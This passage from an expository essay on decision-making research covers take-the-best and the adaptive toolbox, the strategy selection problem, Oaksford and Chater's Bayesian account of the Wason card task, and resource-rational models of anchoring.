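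Ten questions of this kind allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers. Take-the-best predicts only one of them, while the toolbox is compatible with all of them. When the two heuristics give the same answer to a question, a participant who answers differently could still contradict the toolbox, but a researcher can then add a third heuristic that gives the participant's answer. Gigerenzer made much the same complaint about representativeness in 1996.

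Psychologists call the question of how people choose a heuristic the strategy selection problem. Todd and Gigerenzer admitted in 2000 that "we have not yet addressed how individual heuristics are selected". Their partial answer was that most heuristics are made for particular tasks, so only a few will apply at any time. For instance, someone who has heard of both cities cannot decide by recognition, but take-the-best, tallying and the random-order version all still apply. Sweers (2015), in *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, notes that Cooper (2000) and Newell (2005) both gave this unsolved problem as a reason why nobody could test the theory properly.

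### How many people take the best?

Arndt Bröder and Ben Newell ran many of the experiments on take-the-best in separate laboratories, then reviewed them together in *Challenging some common beliefs* (2008). They describe a game in which participants choose between shares and can buy facts about each company before deciding. The game shows which facts people look at, when they stop looking, and what they choose.

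In Newell's studies, people bought fewer facts when the price went up, but on average still more than take-the-best requires. In one experiment, 38% kept paying for a useless fact. Chater and colleagues report that Bröder classified people by their choices and found that 28% roughly followed take-the-best in one study and 53% in another. The share rose to about 65% when information was expensive, but participants in that study could buy facts only in order of validity, which probably raised the share.

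Take-the-best is therefore false as a claim about what everyone does. Its defenders can reply that the toolbox theory never predicted that everyone would use it, since the toolbox holds other tools as well. That defence works only if people switch tools when another would serve them better, and to some extent they do. Across 11 of Bröder's experimental conditions, the share of people using take-the-best rose with its payoff relative to a method that weighs all the facts (correlation 0.83). In every condition, though, many people used the wrong method.

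Bröder's results cast doubt on the assumption, shared by the toolbox account and older theories of decision making, that people use simple heuristics to save mental effort. In a game where take-the-best paid slightly better, its users were slightly more intelligent than the rest. In another such game, 60% used it normally, but only 26% did when they also had to count the nines in a stream of digits. If take-the-best were the easy option, the extra load should have pushed people towards it. Bröder and Newell conclude that weighing up a handful of facts on a screen is not particularly hard, but working out which method the situation rewards is. This makes the selection problem more serious, because the theory leaves out the step that seems to take the most thought.

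### Attempts to say which heuristic people will use

Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed in 2006 that people learn which strategy to use from the rewards it brings. In their model, each strategy has a score that rises by the points a person earns using it, and the chance of using a strategy is its share of the total score. Suppose take-the-best and tallying start with 10 points each, so each has a 50% chance. If a person then earns 20 points using take-the-best and none using tallying, the chance of using take-the-best rises to 30/40, or 75%.

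A model like this makes predictions that could prove false. For example, it implies that people will be slow to give up a strategy with a long record of success, because other strategies need many rounds to catch up. Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer confirmed this when they changed the payoffs after 80 rounds. Most participants kept using the same strategy, and a hint that something had changed made little difference. The model is worse at explaining the first few choices in a new task, when people have nothing yet to learn from, and a researcher still has to decide which strategies to include in the toolbox.

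Bröder and Schiffer had people learn facts about the suspects in an invented crime and later judge from memory which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty. Take-the-best was much more common than in the share game, and this time a second task that took up working memory made people use it more. In similar experiments, people classed as using take-the-best took longer when they had to recall more cues before one separated the options, as they should if they stop at the first cue that does. These results are some of the best evidence for take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein designed as a model of inference from memory. They also let the toolbox predict that people will use the heuristic when facts are hard to retrieve.

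The recognition step has held up less well. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that 90 to 100% of choices agreed with it, even when people had learned facts that pointed the other way. But people can make the choice a rule predicts without using the rule. Bröder and Newell cite a study, conducted under ideal conditions for the rule, in which further knowledge about the recognised city affected the decisions of half the participants.

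Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues (2013) addressed the freedom to add tools by using Bayesian statistics to compare toolboxes of different sizes. A theory that allows many patterns of answers has to spread its probability over all of them, so it gains little support when one of them occurs. For the ten questions above, suppose people slip up 10% of the time, and compare take-the-best alone with a toolbox that picks take-the-best or tallying at random for each question. If someone gives the take-the-best answer all ten times, those answers are about 360 times as probable under take-the-best alone (0.9¹⁰ against 0.5¹⁰). If they give it six times and the tallying answer four times, those answers are about 18 times as probable under the toolbox.

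This largely answers the charge that the toolbox is unfalsifiable, as long as researchers specify in advance which heuristics it contains and the rule for choosing among them. The charge still applies to researchers who only say afterwards that a participant must have switched heuristics.

Newell has suggested that people have a single adjustable method, which he compares to an adjustable spanner, rather than a toolbox of separate strategies. They collect evidence until it favours one option by a large enough margin, the threshold. With a low threshold, they can stop at the first good cue, which looks like take-the-best; with a high one, they go through all the cues, which looks like regression. In 2008 Bröder and Newell thought that existing data were not enough to decide between the two accounts, because every apparent change of strategy might be a change of threshold. The dispute was still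 going on in 2018, when Marewski, Bröder and Glöckner, who had modelled such decisions in different ways, addressed it together in *Some Metatheoretical Reflections on Adaptive Decision Making and the Strategy Selection Problem*.

### Could anyone have acquired a good toolbox?

The remaining objection is about where the toolbox came from. Gigerenzer has often argued that ideal rationality requires impossible amounts of calculation. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) write that most problems of interest are computationally intractable, which is why engineers use heuristics. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have used the same argument against the toolbox.

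Sweers, a student in that group, confirmed in a formal model that using a toolbox is easy. But Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) prove in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* that building a good one is intractable. They describe an environment as a list of situations, each with certain features present or absent and certain actions that would be satisfactory. A toolbox is a set of heuristics plus a selector that picks one of them according to the features present, and a good toolbox chooses satisfactory actions often enough. The time needed to find one grows disproportionately as environments get larger, and no known method avoids this in every case. This holds whether evolution, learning or both do the searching.

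The proof assumes that every heuristic, and the selector too, is a short chain of yes-or-no questions like the one for heart-attack patients. That covers most of the heuristics Gigerenzer has listed, including take-the-best, though not tallying. The proof also assumes, as computer scientists generally believe, that certain problems have no fast general solution. Most importantly, it rules out only a process guaranteed to find a good toolbox in any environment. Finding one may still be easy in some environments, possibly including ours.

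Sweers found restrictions on the environment under which a good toolbox can be built in reasonable time, but it is unknown whether the real world meets them. Rich and colleagues tried several natural solutions, such as letting the toolbox grow along with the environment, but these did not remove the problem. They call the toolbox theory "crucially incomplete" because an appeal to evolution does not yet explain how people came to have good toolboxes, but they do not claim that the theory is false.

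An earlier result by Schmitt and Martignon (2006) seems to make things worse, since it shows that even finding the best order of cues for take-the-best is intractable. Gigerenzer's side has a good answer, which is that take-the-best doesn't look for the best order. It works out each cue's validity separately and ranks the cues by it, which takes a bit of counting and a sort. Todd and Gigerenzer accept that a perfect order would fit known data slightly better, but say that the simple ranking can do better on new data. Someone still has to compare a lot of cities to learn the validities. Also, when Newell and colleagues let people discover useful cues for themselves, participants ranked the cues partly by how often each one settled the question.

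There is no equally simple recipe for a whole toolbox with a selector. But Rich and colleagues point out that Bayesian accounts of the mind also have an intractability problem. Neither side can therefore claim to be more plausible on grounds of tractability.

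## The card and anchoring tasks: Bayesian and resource-rational explanations

Bayesian psychologists start with the problem people are trying to solve in their usual surroundings, rather than with a list of heuristics. They use probability theory to work out the best solution, then check whether people's answers match it. The American psychologist John Anderson developed this method around 1990 and called it rational analysis. Like researchers in ecological rationality, those who use it judge behaviour by how well it fits the environment and accept that people can behave rationally without following rules of logic in their heads, but they use probability theory to define a good fit. One of the best-known applications of rational analysis is to a four-card puzzle that the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s.

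### Which cards to turn over

Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The four on the table show A, D, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants choose the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

Only a card with an A and a number other than 3 breaks the rule. The A might have another number on its back, and the 7 might have an A. The 3 cannot break the rule, whatever letter is on its back. The logical answer is therefore A and 7. In early studies by Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason, only 4% of people gave this answer, while 46% chose A and 3, and 33% chose A alone.

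The logical answer follows the philosopher Karl Popper's view that experiments can refute a general law but never confirm one. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, rejected that standard as outdated. In their view, people choose the cards they expect to be most informative about whether As and 3s are connected at all.

They compare the task to finding out whether eating tripe makes people sick. It makes sense to ask someone who has eaten tripe how they feel, and to ask someone who feels sick what they have eaten. Asking a healthy person, who corresponds to the 7 card, is less useful if few people eat tripe, because they will almost always say they haven't eaten any, whether or not tripe is harmful.

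To make this exact, Oaksford and Chater compare two hypotheses, that the rule holds and that letters and numbers have no connection. They measure uncertainty in bits:

uncertainty = −Σ P(hypothesis) × log₂ P(hypothesis)

At even odds the uncertainty is 1 bit, and when one hypothesis is certain it is 0. A card's expected gain is the average drop in uncertainty from turning it over. Suppose that 10% of cards have an A and 20% have a 3. For the A card, the calculation goes like this:

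1. If the rule holds, the back must show a 3. If there is no connection, the chance of a 3 is 20%. At even odds between the hypotheses, the overall chance of a 3 is 60%.
2. If a 3 appears, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the rule from 50% to 1/1.2, or 83%. That leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty.
3. If another number appears, the rule is false and no uncertainty remains.
4. The average uncertainty left is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.39 bits, so the expected gain is 0.61 bits.

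The same calculation for the other cards gives the gains below. The last column shows how often people chose each card in the 34 experiments Oaksford and Chater pooled, which had 845 participants in total.

| Card | Expected gain | Share of people choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 bits | 89% |
| 3 | 0.15 bits | 62% |
| 7 | 0.05 bits | 25% |
| D | 0.01 bits | 16% |

These gains follow the revised model in Oaksford and Chater's *Optimal data selection* (2003), assuming the rule has no exceptions. In the 1994 version, the D card's gain is zero. The revised gains are in the same order as people's choices, but their sizes match less well. The A card is four times as informative as the 3, but people choose it only about one and a half times as often. The revised model therefore needs another formula to turn gains into choices.

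Turning the 3 gives more information than turning the 7 only when As and 3s are rare. If 40% of cards had an A and 50% had a 3, the information gains would be 0.31 bits for A, 0.24 for 7, 0.12 for 3 and 0.09 for D, so the logically correct cards, A and 7, would be the best choice. Oaksford and Chater argue that people assume rarity unless told otherwise, because most everyday categories, such as tables, cars or gorillas, cover only a small part of the world.

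### Does rarity change people's choices?

In 1997 Oaksford, Chater and two colleagues tested the assumption with a simpler task. Participants could choose only between cards with the feature named in the second half of the rule (like the 3) and cards without it (like the 7). As the feature became more common, they chose fewer cards with it and more without it, as the model predicts.

Klaus Oberauer and colleagues then varied the frequencies in three experiments. The first showed trends in the predicted direction, but the other two showed no effect, and the researchers concluded that the model does not explain the task. Oaksford and Chater replied that participants in those two experiments had learned the frequencies in a pack of 1,000 cards, but the four test cards came from a random sample of about 50, in which the frequencies could have differed. When Oaksford and Wakefield removed this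 sampling step and showed people 40 cards one at a time, the frequencies affected their choices as predicted. They borrowed the one-by-one presentation from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's work on counts.

Research using imaginary patients also supports the probabilistic account. Green and Over asked people how many patients of each kind they would examine to test whether a disease causes a raised temperature. About 70% wanted to see some patients of all four kinds, but more of the kinds corresponding to the A and 3 cards. Someone applying a logical rule would have no reason to choose patients this way.

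The evidence that rarity matters is fairly good, but the model's close fit is less impressive. The model fitted 33 of the 34 pooled experiments, but Oaksford and Chater chose the two probabilities separately for each experiment to best match four numbers. Oberauer's group had instead used the frequencies that participants were told, and the model fitted poorly. Oaksford and Chater answer that people overestimate low probabilities, underestimate high ones and bring expectations from everyday life. That may be true, but it gives the model more room to fit whatever people do.

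Other critics disputed the norm. The psychologist Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis would agree with logic. Oaksford and Chater denied this in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996). Who is right depends on whether the rule covers only the four cards on the table or a larger pack from which they were drawn. If it covers only the four cards, turning over the 3 is useless, because no letter on its back could break the rule. If the cards are a sample from a larger pack, an A behind the 3 is evidence for the rule. Oaksford and Chater accept that once people realise the rule applies only to the four cards, prior knowledge about how common As and 3s are is irrelevant. Whether choosing A and 3 is a mistake therefore depends on how people interpret the task, and the usual wording favours the four-card reading.

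### The logical minority

Stanovich and West, who used cognitive ability to judge disputed norms of reasoning, gave students a version of the card task about destinations and means of travel. The 17 students who gave the logical answer had an average SAT score of 1,270, compared with 1,187 for the other 197. Of the others, the 97 who chose the equivalent of A and 3 averaged 1,195.

By Stanovich and West's method, this is evidence against the claim that A and 3 is the best answer to the question as set. It also answers critics who doubted that people who choose the 7 are more able than the others. But it does not refute the information-gain model as an account of what most people do. Oaksford and Chater offer the model as a theory of fast, automatic thinking, and accept that some people, especially more intelligent ones, also learn explicit rules of logic. They estimate that at most 10% of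 university students use such rules on this task. The scores also don't show that A and 7 would be the better choice for someone investigating a real connection between rare things. As with the Linda problem, high scorers may just have had a better sense of what the tester wanted, and the group of 17 here is even smaller than the one in that study.

When the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, 143 of 215 students correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the underage person. The difference in SAT scores was also much smaller, at 1,206 against 1,170. Most people can therefore look for rule-breakers when a rule is meant to control behaviour. Oaksford and Chater explain such cases with a separate theory, in which people seek the most useful outcome rather than the most information. This is reasonable, since catching an underage drinker is different from testing a hypothesis,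 but the information-gain model then covers only some versions of the task.

### Anchoring

The information-gain model describes which cards are worth choosing, but not how people work this out or how much time and effort it takes. Resource rationality takes that time and effort into account. On this view, a rational person makes the best use of limited time and computing power, and may stop thinking before reaching the best answer. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths applied the idea to anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting value.

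In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration of anchoring, a wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated it. The median estimate was 25 for participants who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. People can also supply their own anchor. Someone estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start from 100°C and adjust downwards.

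Lieder and Griffiths propose that people adjust from the anchor until another step would cost more than it gains. Suppose an estimate starts 100 units off and each step removes a fifth of the remaining error. The first step removes 20 units, the second 16, and the third 12.8. After n steps, the remaining error is:

error = 100 × 0.8ⁿ

If the time for one step matters as much as 2 units of error, the eleventh step is still worth taking because it removes about 2.1 units. The twelfth would remove only 1.7, so adjustment stops with about 9 units of error left. If the time matters as much as 4 units, adjustment stops after 8 steps with about 17 units left. In both cases the remaining error is biased towards the anchor, and a person who kept going would lose more in time than they gained in accuracy.

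In the full model, the mind considers a small random change to the estimate at each step and tends to accept it if the new value is more plausible. With enough steps, the starting value would no longer matter, but the best trade-off between time and accuracy usually comes well before that point. The model accounts for ten findings about anchoring, including why rewarding accuracy has a different effect when people supply the anchor themselves.

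Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested new predictions in two experiments that varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher, whether the anchor was their own or provided. The model predicts this, although a cruder rule such as "hurry when the time penalty is high" would also predict the direction of both effects.

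Newer evidence challenges the idea of adjustment itself. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues formalized the view that people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too early. They tested it in a preregistered study and found no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from anchors. The random model allows steps in different directions, but it still implies that estimates move away from the anchor on average as people take more steps, so it needs to pass tests of this kind too.

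The account also doesn't explain why people in the wheel of fortune task would start from a number they know to be random, though it does explain when they stop adjusting. Starting there is harder to defend as a good use of limited time, since any rough guess of their own would probably have been a better start.

### Deriving heuristics and choosing among them

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned the approach into a general method. A researcher specifies the problem, the mental operations available to people and what each operation costs, and then calculates the best heuristic, h*:

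h* = the heuristic with the highest (expected value of the result − expected cost of thinking)

If the model fits people badly, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. The method can produce heuristics that Gigerenzer's school would recognise. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof by Andrew Caplin and colleagues that satisficing (taking the first option that is good enough) is the best strategy for certain problems in which information takes time or effort to gather.

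Todd and Gigerenzer had rejected this kind of optimisation because working out when to stop can be harder than the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people do not have to do the calculation themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good heuristics for most decisions. Rich and colleagues' proof that building a good toolbox is intractable raises a difficulty for this reply, because it applies to evolution and learning too. Lieder and Griffiths accept that these processes have limits and do not expect people's heuristics to be perfect.

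The method also offers a solution to the strategy selection problem. In *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* (2017), Lieder and Griffiths proposed that people learn to predict how accurate each strategy will be on a given problem and how long it will take, then choose the one with the best balance of the two. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 points. Take-the-best is right 71% of the time and takes 4 seconds, while weighing all the cues is right 75% of the time and takes 10 seconds. If 1 point is deducted per second, take-the-best has the higher average score, 67 points to 65. If half a point is deducted per second, weighing all the cues does better, 70 to 69. Rieskamp and Otto's earlier model gave each strategy a single score based on past rewards. Predicting from a problem's features instead allows people to choose sensibly on problems they have not met before, and four experiments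 supported the model's distinctive predictions.

In 2019 Florian Mohnert, Thorsten Pachur and Lieder addressed the complaint that researchers can add tools to the toolbox at will. They inferred each person's strategies from that person's choices between gambles, assuming that people choose rationally among the strategies they have. Their model was better than any single strategy or earlier toolbox model at predicting choices it had not been fitted to. In 2024 Paul Krueger, Frederick Callaway and colleagues used machine learning to search for the best strategies for many kinds of gambles. They found new heuristics as well as known ones such as take-the-best. In a large experiment, people adapted their strategies to the type of gamble, though not as fully as they could have.

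Critics had asked for the toolbox to include a falsifiable rule for choosing strategies, and these models specify one. They also make heuristics and optimisation less opposed than the earlier dispute suggested, because a simple heuristic can be the solution to an optimisation problem that takes account of the time and effort of thinking. So far, though, most of the evidence on how people choose strategies comes from tasks in which the experimenter sets the possible outcomes and often the price of information.

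### Objections to resource rationality

Researchers can choose the penalty for each step of adjustment after seeing the results. In the anchoring example, stopping after 5 steps is optimal if each step carries a penalty of between about 6.6 and 8.2 units of error, and some penalty will justify almost any other stopping point. A researcher who sees only where people stop can therefore almost always call them rational. The best reply is to set or measure the penalties independently, as the anchoring experiments did when they raised the penalty for time or errors. If people had adjusted more when the penalty for time was higher, that would have been evidence against the model. But it is easier to test whether people respond to penalties in the right direction than whether they stop at the best point, and only the second test would show that they use their resources optimally.

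Dobromir Rahnev, a cognitive scientist, objected that Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for researchers but sometimes treat it as a fact about people. In 2020 they call it a "methodological device" and write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Yet in a summary of his thesis, Lieder (2020) writes that anchoring and availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) "reflect the rational use of finite time and bounded cognitive resources." The distinction matters because researchers using the method revise their assumptions when a model fails, so a good fit after several revisions is weak evidence that people are optimal, unless the final model also predicts new results better than models without optimisation.

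Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues raised a different problem, belief polarisation. Evidence against a belief should weaken it at least slightly, but when the belief is central to someone's identity, such evidence can make them hold it more strongly. Their classic example is a cult whose members became more committed after the date they had predicted for the end of the world passed uneventfully. Limited resources can explain why people change their minds too little, just as stopping early leaves an estimate too close to the anchor, but not why people would move in the wrong direction.

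One reply is that Bayes' rule sometimes permits this. Alan Jern and colleagues showed in 2014 that two people who update correctly on the same evidence can move further apart if they have different background beliefs. For instance, someone who thinks a newspaper always lies about a politician can reasonably take its criticism as a good sign. Another reply is that holding on to a belief has value because a person who gives it up could lose friends. Both explanations are possible, but neither depends on limited time or computing power. The second also gives researchers another quantity to adjust after the fact, unless they can measure how much the belief is worth to the person.

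Gigerenzer's more basic objection is that in a large world, where nobody can list the possible outcomes or their probabilities, there is no best solution to calculate, and accounting for the time and effort of thinking makes the calculation harder still. Lieder and Griffiths have a partial answer, because they also define a version of h* that is best given the limited information a person, or evolution, has gathered about the environment. The person does not need to know what the environment is really like. But the calculation still averages over possible environments, so someone has to list them and say how likely each one is. An experimenter can do this for laboratory gambles. For choosing a career or preparing for an unfamiliar crisis, the researcher has to invent the list, and which heuristic comes out as best may depend on what the list omits.
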